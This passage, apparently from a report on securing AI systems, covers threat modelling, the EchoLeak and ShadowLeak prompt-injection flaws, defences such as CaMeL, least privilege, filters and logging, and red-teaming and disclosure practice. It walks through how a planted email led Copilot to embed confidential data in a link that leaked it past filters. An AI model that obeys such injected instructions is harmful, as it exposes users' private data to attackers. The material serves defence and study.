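The ranking of these threats depends on the system. In 2023 Musser and colleagues wrote that most attacks on modern machine learning had taken place in research settings, although people had been trying to get past spam filters for decades. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud should put adversarial inputs near the top of its list, because criminals profit directly from getting past the model. A company that rents a general-purpose model to book flights has less reason to worry about them. It also has little reason to worry about someone copying the model, since almost anything worth copying could be copied from the supplier instead.

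### Attacks that cross over

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads. The model receives this text in the same prompt as its owner's instructions and cannot reliably separate what it should follow from what it should only read. If the model has tools, the injected instructions can cause it to take actions on a computer.

SQL injection is an older cyber security problem that looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and a badly written program carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command and the user's input to the database separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that natural language has no fixed structure that a program could check an email against in the same way. The practical remedies mostly limit what a deceived model can reach.

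The damage therefore depends on access. An email assistant is dangerous when it has private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

Attacks can also cross in the other direction, from an ordinary break-in to the model's answers. For example, an intruder can use a stolen password to alter the documents that an assistant searches, which changes what it tells people. The cyber security team might record this as a few edited files and never check who has relied on the assistant's answers since.

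### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot is an example of a complete path. Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office programs that answers employees' questions by searching their mail and documents. Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which rated it critical and fixed it in May. The flaw became public in June as EchoLeak and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

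In Reddy and Gujral's threat model, the attacker wanted internal information and had no account at the company or access to Copilot, but could email an employee. The employee occasionally used Copilot for normal work, and Copilot could read whatever the employee could read.

The attack began with an email that read like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything. Microsoft had safeguards in place, including a filter for injected instructions and limits on links and outside connections, but each had a gap.

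According to the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the data at risk included the chat history and anything Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, stored files or Teams messages. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no customer setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft said the attack had affected no customers.

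| Step | Software review alone | Model test alone |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The mail server works properly and there is no malicious attachment | Outside the test |
| Copilot retrieves it with internal documents | The employee is allowed to read both | Outside the test |
| The model follows the email's instructions | There is no faulty line of code to find | The tester can see this failure |
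| The answer contains an address with data in it | The reviewer may find the gap in the link filter, but it looks minor | The answer is only text |
| The employee's software loads the address | The connection is one that the rules permit | Outside the test |

A software reviewer could have found the gaps in the link filter and the connection rules, but they would have seemed unimportant because outsiders were not supposed to be able to write anything in Copilot's answers. A model tester could have shown that the model obeyed instructions in a document, but a model on its own has no access to a mailbox and cannot send anything. To see the danger, someone had to know both that strangers could influence the answer and that the employee's software would act on it. A reviewer who treated every answer as if a stranger had written it would have come close, but that already requires knowing how models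 fail.

Reddy and Gujral's analysis supports this. They compared the steps of the attack with OWASP's lists for language models and for ordinary web applications, and with NIST's security controls, and found relevant entries in all three. Microsoft's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, called the flaw "AI command injection", after a familiar software flaw. Ravia prefers "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data, and argues that defenders need more specific categories than prompt injection. That argument has some merit, though Aim Labs also sold a product to detect scope violations.

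Claims that EchoLeak was the first of its kind need qualifying. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a working product, but nobody is known to have used it against a real victim. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, including Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, reported to Microsoft in February 2024, in which a malicious email led Copilot to collect private data and hide it in a link that the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and about six months later Aim Labs had a version that needed no click. A threat list that recorded the general path, from a stranger's email through the assistant to an outside address, would have remained useful after Microsoft fixed the first flaw.

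The path can also run outside the company's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent ran on the provider's side and sent the stolen data from there, so monitoring on the victim's browser and computers could have shown nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. A company that lists only paths through machines it owns would miss this path.

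### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. One of the risks was "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", and 103 of the specialists claimed expertise in it.

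The experts did not rate this risk among the five most severe. Those five did include the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, which the experts gave an average 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The panel was therefore more worried about attackers using AI than about attacks on AI systems. Still, the experts gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, but attacks on AI systems were not among them.

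These percentages are better for comparing risks than for making predictions. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The definition of the security risk covered AI systems, programming tools and hardware together, so an organisation can't learn from the rating whether to worry more about stolen passwords or poisoned data.

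The experts considered finance highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the analysis. The experts thought providers of computing power and data were fairly safe from most AI risks but more exposed to attacks on AI systems.

The written comments are more useful for drawing up a threat list. One expert insisted that the vulnerability is in the AI system, not the model, and that nobody expects a system to secure itself. Another traced the problem to the model's design, because it processes every prompt the same way whether an administrator or a user wrote it. EchoLeak suggests that both are partly right: the model could not distinguish between instructions from different sources, and the system around it allowed that weakness to cause a leak. A third expert objected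 to rating users as highly vulnerable, arguing that users suffer the harm while developers and the companies deploying AI are exposed to attack. A threat list can accommodate this by recording separately where an attack enters and who bears the consequences.

### When one team writes the list alone

If only the cyber security team lists the threats to the travel assistant, its list will probably include stolen passwords, malicious attachments, unpatched servers and compromised packages. It will describe email as a danger to employees, who may click on something, and the assistant as an internal application with a valid account. The team may never connect email with the assistant, because in its experience an email without an attachment or a link does nothing until a person acts on it.

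If only the AI team writes the list, it may include prompt injection, poisoned data and users who try to talk the model out of its rules, but it may omit the administrator's account that controls the model's standing instructions. An intruder with that account's password can rewrite the instructions without having to persuade the model.

Published work on red teams has the same gaps. In the review that Sinha and colleagues cite, none of the 69 papers on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported scanning a system for weak points or exploiting ordinary software. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since researchers have little reason to write up routine scanning. Still, a company that hired one team of each kind could easily receive two thorough reports, neither of which included an attack path from an email, through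 a model, to an outside server.

To find that path, the teams have to trace routes through the system together, because combining their two lists would not reveal it. At each step, they need someone who can say what the software permits and what the model might do. MITRE (2026) did something similar for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. It matched attack patterns to techniques in ATLAS, drew the sequence in which they occurred and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on. The travel assistant's ability to send data outside the company is one likely chokepoint, because a thief with a stolen password and a stranger with a cleverly worded email might both need it.

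## Choosing defences for AI systems

Once a team knows the paths an attacker could take, it can choose where to block them. The familiar defences from cyber security all help to protect AI systems: limiting access, isolating risky programs, keeping commands apart from data, logging what happens, and layering defences so that one failure does not compromise the whole system. Most of their weak points with AI arise because a language model processes its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same way.

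### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. It carries over well to AI systems because it works whatever the model outputs. If the travel assistant's account can't delete mail, no email can make the assistant delete any.

The rules for granting access need extending, though, because an assistant handles text from people with very different rights. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. Strangers can't send files from the company's server, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is reading a stranger's email.

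Least privilege offers less protection when an attack needs only the access that the agent's task already requires. Researchers often test agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attackers' instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted AgentDojo's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that the ordinary task never uses, so limiting the agent to that task's actions would stop it. In the other 47, the ordinary actions could be enough for the attack, since an agent that can pay a landlord, for example, can also pay a thief.

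A company can require an employee to approve each risky action, but people who see too many requests start to approve them all. Agents can reduce the number of requests by planning better. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared agents that had to get approval for anything their security rules did not allow. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the most basic agent completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, while an agent that considered the rules when planning completed 59.1 per cent.

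### Isolation

Isolation, a common cyber security defence, also works for any part of an AI system that can run on its own. If a travel assistant's model writes a small program to compare fares, the surrounding software can run that program on a temporary machine with no network connection. But each connection a task requires weakens the isolation, and the assistant needs access to a mailbox and a way to book flights.

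Engineers can instead isolate the part of an AI system that reads untrusted text. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed using one model that has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a later collection of such designs by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. This kind of isolation leaves an agent able to do less, because the designs restrict agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

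### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection also hides commands in data, and cyber security has already dealt with it. Suppose a hotel's website asks guests for a surname and looks up their bookings. A careless programmer pastes whatever the guest types into a command in SQL, the language that databases read:

`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = '[what the guest typed]'`

The database receives a single string of text and uses the quotation marks to find where the surname ends. A guest who types the right punctuation can end the surname early and add a command, which the database will run.

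The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it (`surname = ?`) and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the gap, and it treats the surname only as a value to compare with its records. If a guest types a command instead of a surname, the database looks for a booking under that text and finds none.

This largely solved the problem, though it took a long time. According to David C, SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. After a decade of break-ins, programming tools got safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare.

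A language model does not separate commands from data the way a parameterised database query does. If *c* is the command and *d* is the data, the database computes run(parse(*c*), *d*). It parses *c* independently of *d*, so nothing in *d* can change what the command means. A language model computes the probability of the next piece of text given everything before it, *p*(next | *c* ∥ *d*), where ∥ means that the software has joined the two end to end. Every word of *d* can therefore affect the result in the same way as a word of *c*.

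Developers can make prompt injection less likely to work by marking the data with special symbols or training the model to prioritise its owner's instructions. But David C argues that both methods only impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

The post suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but if they can't fix a language model, they have to limit what it can do when someone deceives it, using safeguards that are not language models. The post advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. It also accepts that a system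 that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Separating commands from data therefore does not fit *inside* a language model. Engineers can still try to separate them in the software around it.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to do this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as the first credible defence that did not rely on adding more AI. It develops Willison's two-model design and has four parts:

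- The *planning model* sees the user's request but no emails, files or web pages. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
- The *reading model* extracts facts from untrusted text. It has no tools.
- The *interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the plan and calls the tools. It attaches tags to each value that record where the value came from and who may read it.
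- The *policies* are rules that the interpreter checks before each action, using the tags.

For the request to move Thursday's flight if the date of a conference has changed, the planning model might write:

```
email = find_email("conference date")
date = reading_model("When is the conference?", email)
if date != thursday:
    book_flight(date)
```

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the employee's itinerary, the reading model may follow it, but it can only return a value for `date`. The plan has no step that forwards anything, and the planning model never receives the email. In the notation above, CaMeL computes run(plan(*request*), *data*), which has the same form as a parameterised query.

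CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan. The text can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes, and it can supply false values. For example, a stranger could give the wrong date. CaMeL therefore needs tags and policies as well as two models. The interpreter tags the date as coming from an outsider's email, and a policy can require the employee to confirm any booking based on it.

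The guarantee does not cover some attacks. If a user tells an agent to read a bill and pay it, and an attacker has replaced the bill, the agent will do as the user asked and pay the attacker. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. Garby and colleagues point out that the same kind of case also defeated their system, and that the only way to stop it would be to judge the bill's contents or ban the agent from acting on such files.

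Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tagging. The interpreter tags a variable when secret data causes it to change, but not when the data causes it to stay the same, so an unchanged, untagged variable can reveal a secret. This would probably be hard to exploit because an attacker can't write the plan, but it means the guarantee depends on a program that nobody has formally proved correct.

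Combining several protected agents creates another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave CaMeL to each of three cooperating agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database. An instruction planted in the database passed safely through two agents as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the pasted text as a trusted instruction and also emailed the data to an outsider. CaMeL's design had not separated instructions from data in messages between agents, which left them open to the same problem as SQL injection. The fix was to have agents send one another instructions and values separately, as a parameterised query does.

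### CaMeL's cost

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo but completes fewer ordinary tasks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's original results for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL's task completion rate ranged from 62.5 per cent in banking to 81.4 per cent in office work, and one attack in 963 succeeded. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 1.4 per cent of the travel tasks.

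Later tests on newer models separate two reasons why CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. CaMeL has to plan before it sees any data, so it can't add a step, as an ordinary agent can, when a search result shows that the task needs one. Its policies also forbid some of what users ask for. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) and Garby and colleagues each report results with the policies on and off, while Peters-Gill and colleagues report results only with them off.

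| Share of ordinary tasks completed | Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, cooperating agents | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | – |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, cooperating agents | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | – |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | – | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, messaging | Opus 4.8 | – | 76% | 29% |

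Planning ahead seems to reduce task completion less as models improve, with the drop falling from about 40 percentage points with GPT-4.1 to 13 with GPT-5.5. The drop caused by the policies doesn't seem to shrink in this way. In the messaging test, four recent models completed 13 to 17 of the 21 tasks with policies off and only 4 to 6 with them on. A better planner can't help if the user wants something the policy prohibits, such as acting on the contents of a web page.

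Other tests had similar results. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against its adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks for agents that did shopping, daily errands or work on the coding site GitHub, because its planning model could not lay out those tasks in advance. Most of these comparisons come from researchers promoting rival designs, who had little reason to tune CaMeL well. The more favourable figures from Peters-Gill and colleagues have the opposite problem, because Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, is a co-author.

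CaMeL also takes more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapted it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, put the overhead at 1.88 times the text an undefended agent processes. The reading model has the easier job, so a user may offset some of this by running it on their own machine. Willison notes that private documents then never reach the company that supplies the planning model.

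Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires users to do this. Even experts can't express every policy they might want. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no natural way to require an agent to resolve an incident ticket before it finishes, because CaMeL checks one action at a time. *CaMeLoT* adds a program that checks the whole plan before it runs.

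A company might reasonably accept all this for an agent that makes payments from a short list of standard tasks. If a general office assistant completed only a third of its tasks, employees would probably switch the protection off.

### Filters and trained resistance

Most other defences are meant to make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. Some filter the text before the model reads it, some mark or repeat parts of the prompt, and some train the model on examples of attacks. They are easier to install than CaMeL and often score well.

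Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used a second language model to remove suspicious instructions from everything an agent's tools returned. On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 57.7 per cent to zero. The agent still completed 74 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 83 per cent without the defence and 53.6 per cent in CaMeL's published results. The researchers concluded that the attacks in such tests were too weak, because a simple filter should not get a perfect score.

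*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence instead of reusing a fixed list, and more than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two defences that work by marking or repeating parts of the prompt let through as little as 1 per cent of the standard attacks but over 95 per cent of the adapted ones. Five of the 14 researchers had helped to design CaMeL, another defence, so they stood to gain if its competitors failed. The other nine had not worked on CaMeL, and the team checked every successful attack by hand.

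Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. The success rate ranged from 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none of their 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though they warn that this may reflect the attacks they used.

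A success rate of 0.5 per cent is low for one email, but a persistent attacker can send many. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent. Willison similarly writes that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, referring to filters that catch 99 per cent of attacks.

Trained resistance can still be useful. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that work through a command line and found that a defence built into the model clearly reduced successful attacks, whereas adapted versions of CaMeL and another system that restricts privileges did not. The finding about those two systems applies only to the adapted versions. They probably failed to help because a command line is one tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools an agent may use hardly restricts it. For such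 an agent, a more resistant model may be more useful than poorly fitting permissions. The travel assistant has a few well-defined tools, so fixed limits on those tools should come first.

### Logging

An ordinary log records which account did what and when, but AI systems need fuller logs. If the travel assistant sends a file to an outsider, an ordinary log will show only that an authorised account sent an email. An investigator also needs the text the model had read to find out why it sent the file. David C therefore suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input, output and tool use. Attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection over several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

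Full records of what a model has read will contain private mail and customer data, so the log must itself be protected. The company may also not hold all the records if the agent runs on the supplier's computers, as with ShadowLeak. A log can help prevent an attack only if a person or program reads it in time. Designs like CaMeL could make checking the log easier, since the interpreter already tracks where each value came from.

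### Layered protection

Security teams usually combine several defences, so that if an attack gets past one, another may stop it. This helps less when the defences fail on the same attacks.

Suppose a company has three layers, *A*, *B* and *C*, and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. The probability that an attack gets past all of them is

P(*A* misses) × P(*B* misses, given that *A* missed) × P(*C* misses, given that *A* and *B* missed).

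If layers *A*, *B* and *C* each miss 10 per cent of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the attacks that beat *A* also beat *B* and *C*, 10 per cent get through (0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1), the same as with *A* alone. Most real cases lie in between. If *B* misses half of what *A* missed, and *C* misses 80 per cent of what is left, 4 per cent get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04).

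Three filters built on language models will probably let through closer to 10 per cent of attacks than 0.1 per cent, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. Attackers can also raise each layer's miss rate above 10 per cent. If they adapt their attacks until each layer misses 90 per cent, as Nasr and colleagues did with single defences, even three independent layers let through 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent.

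Layers of defence work better together when they depend on different things. The travel assistant could have a filter that looks for suspicious text, a spending limit in the booking software and a network rule that blocks messages to unknown addresses. An email that gets past the filter has no effect on the spending limit, because the limit does not depend on the email's wording.

Extra layers also block legitimate work. If three filters each wrongly stop 5 per cent of ordinary requests, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent. Filters whose errors are independent stop more attacks than filters that make the same mistakes, but they also block more legitimate requests.

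### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are files, so cyber security practice applies more directly to them than to the model's behaviour. A developer can limit which accounts may read the weights, require two people to approve any copy, and let researchers run the model without giving them the ability to download it.

The size of a model's weights also helps protect them from theft. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, and the developer caps the outgoing connection from the machines that hold them at one megabyte per second. A thief would need more than 11 days to send them out, which gives the developer time to notice. The model can still answer customers under such a cap because text takes up little space. The cap is less useful for protecting a customer database, which may be small enough for a thief to send out in minutes.

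Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them in memory to run the model. An intruder who controls that computer can then copy them. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by having the processor set aside a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read. It doesn't stop someone from copying a model by collecting its answers, or from manipulating its behaviour with an email, because both attacks work through the model's intended inputs and outputs.

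The experts that Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority for AI security. A "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device built to hold model weights, came eighth. Neither made their top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing. The closest item to weight protection on that list was government help with background checks on people who have access to sensitive AI systems, which came tenth. A laboratory that expects hostile states to target its models may need the hardware anyway, but most organisations would do better to start by limiting access.

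The rankings come from a small group. Fourteen people attended the workshop that scored importance, and seven more judged difficulty. The authors' declared commercial interests bear on some priorities more than others. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments and whose researchers helped to design the study. The disclosure says that recommendations on red-teaming, auditing and standards could expand Irregular's market. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents and could gain from work on permissions for agents, which ranked third in importance. The disclosure does not connect either company with confidential computing or the weight module. RAND, a research organisation that employs several of the authors, had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

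### Flaws that nobody can remove

Even if nobody can fix prompt injection, AI doesn't necessarily lie outside normal security practice. Security teams normally repair the flaws they find, but they also live with some that they can't remove. Sinha and colleagues give two examples.

Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the processor's short-term memory. Another program can then time certain operations to deduce data it has no permission to read. Manufacturers can't simply remove this feature, because much of a processor's speed depends on it. Confidential computing also relies on the processor to keep programs apart, so Spectre is a reason not to treat it as a perfect barrier.

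The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Its designers included no way to check whether these announcements are true, so a network can announce someone else's addresses and receive their traffic. The whole internet depends on BGP, and it is too entrenched to replace.

Sinha and colleagues say that in both cases the industry patches known attacks, adds safeguards that make attacks harder to carry out, and relies on several layers of defence. The NCSC's advice on prompt injection is much the same.

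The comparison is only partly reassuring. An attacker generally has to run code on the victim's processor and make delicate measurements to exploit Spectre, and needs control of a network to abuse BGP. A prompt injection may need only an email in plain English. Safeguards that make an attack take ten times as much effort are therefore less useful when the attack takes almost no effort without them.

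Sinha and colleagues note that AI systems, unlike BGP, are not yet locked into insecure designs, so developers can still adopt architectures that do not depend on the model being secure. That will become harder as companies connect more assistants to their mailboxes and payment systems.

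## Testing AI systems and handling the flaws found

The limits a company puts on its travel assistant may not work as planned, so testers have to attack the assistant before outsiders do and report any flaws to someone who can fix them. Cyber security has established routines for both testing and reporting. The testing routine mostly needs additions to work for AI. The bigger difficulties arise when a flaw has no patch or when people disagree about whether it is a flaw.

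### How a red-team exercise runs

CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, traces red-teaming to American war games in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". It describes the practice as fairly mature in cyber security and the term as fuzzier in AI. A cyber exercise has roughly five stages:

1. *Pre-engagement.* The owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which cover what the testers may attack, which kind of attacker they should imitate, what they must not damage and when they may publish. The rules also give the testers legal protection.
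2. *Scanning.* The testers map the machines, connections and software they can reach.
3. *Vulnerability analysis.* They work out which weaknesses a real attacker would probably use.
4. *Exploitation.* They use those weaknesses and see how far they get.
5. *Reporting.* They show the owner what they did, argue for how serious it is and help to plan the repairs.

The stages stay the same when the target contains a model, but some of the work in them changes. Before testing starts, the owner has to decide which outputs count as failures and, if the exercise covers harm to people, bring in specialists such as psychologists or virologists. A tester who reads a confidential file has clearly succeeded, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes a public exercise whose judges spent a whole weekend evaluating every report by hand.

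During exploitation, the testers have to repeat their attacks. An ordinary exploit that works once will usually work again on the same version of the software, but a model chooses its output by probability, so the same malicious email may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards (formerly the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI), measured this effect in tests of agent hijacking. Repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

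Testers, like attackers, may need many attempts before an attack succeeds, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a system can resist it. If an attack succeeds in 1 per cent of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A company therefore learns very little from sending its assistant one malicious email and seeing the assistant ignore it.

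Testers also have to update their attacks. NIST reports that an upgraded version of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. When the government's testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model, the attacks' success rate rose sharply. A company therefore can't rely on last year's test, or on its supplier's test of an older model. Sinha and colleagues also advise testers to vary inputs and surroundings at random, which may expose some of the rarer failures.

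A test can also be too easy on the attacker if it counts attacks that the user would notice. An attack on the travel assistant is less useful to a thief if the assistant tells the employee what it did. In the public competition on 13 leading models, attackers had to hijack the agent without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI agent can be compromised you'd never know*). They still succeeded at least once against every model, according to NIST.

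### Whether to merge the red teams

Sinha and colleagues base their case for merging AI and cyber red teams partly on the review of red-team papers mentioned earlier, which several of them helped write. The review recorded which stages of a red-team exercise each group of papers covered.

| Stage | Cyber red-team papers (69) | AI red-team papers (99) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement | Some | None |
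| Scanning | Some | None |
| Vulnerability analysis | Some | None |
| Exploiting ordinary software | Some | None |
| Exploiting an AI component | None | All |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI and cyber red teams each have strengths the other lacks. AI red teams know how models fail, but they often don't specify which attacker they are imitating. For example, critics have complained that researchers studying jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) rarely check whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search. AI red teams also rely on research code that often nobody maintains. Cyber red teams have standard rules of engagement and well-maintained collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, and have already adapted to the internet and cloud services. Sinha and colleagues think that extending cyber red teaming to AI would be faster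 and cheaper than starting again.

Others in this dispute think AI differs in kind and that each type of red team should concentrate on its own problems. They worry that a cyber security team would look for break-ins and miss a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Gavin Klondike, a panellist quoted in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, calls AI red teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it includes safety, ethics and the system's behaviour. Some also want separate reward schemes for people who find AI flaws, with different rules for testers.

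Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through a model. This is convincing for the travel assistant but doesn't help much with the medical advice, where there is no attacker to imitate. Their position also suits the employer of Sinha and several co-authors, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, one of the established bodies that would take on the extra work.

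The two sides are partly talking about different tests. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes red teaming of a whole system, from its design to its retirement, from red teaming of the model alone, and recommends teams with a mixture of skills. A company could run one joint exercise, under ordinary rules of engagement, on the ways a stranger could use an email to reach its bank account. It could test separately whether the model gives sound advice, and the people running that test would not need to know how to scan a network.

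### From private report to publication

When testers or outsiders find a flaw in someone else's product, they normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix it, giving them time to do so and then publishing. During this process the flaw gets a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw, and usually a CVSS score for its severity. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, a supplier usually covers its own products, while researchers and coordinators cover the flaws they handle. The CVE Program had more than 400 such partners in 40 countries by its 25th anniversary.

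Microsoft handled EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, much like an ordinary flaw. After receiving a private report, it reserved a CVE number on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

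A CVE record normally lists the affected versions so that customers can check whether their own copy is safe, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows no version number for Copilot. Microsoft runs the service, so customers have to trust Microsoft that the fix is in place. The same is true of other online services, but it matters more for AI because so many companies rent the models they use.

### Four differences found in 2022

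In July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Georgetown and Stanford universities held a workshop on whether the usual process for handling software flaws could also handle flaws in AI. Musser and colleagues reported four ways AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws. Each difference causes trouble at a different step of the process.

An AI system's flaws depend on how its training data and training method interact, so they are hard to predict. No one can test every input a user might type. A developer who receives a report of a failure may be able to reproduce it but not identify its cause.

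Flaws in AI systems may be expensive or impossible to fix. Patching a model can mean retraining it, and the retrained model may do worse on ordinary inputs. Workshop participants therefore expected owners to leave systems running with known flaws and to reduce the risk in other ways. This undermines coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps quiet for a while because a fix is coming. Without a fix, publishing the flaw helps attackers, but keeping quiet leaves other users unprotected. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer deadlines and including more parties in the discussion, especially for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

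Flaws in AI systems may be short-lived or limited to certain devices, because some organisations retrain their models continually on new data and others adjust a central model separately for many devices. An attack or repair that works on one version may not work on another. A CVE record written in March could therefore describe a flaw that no longer exists in June, or one that exists on only some phones.

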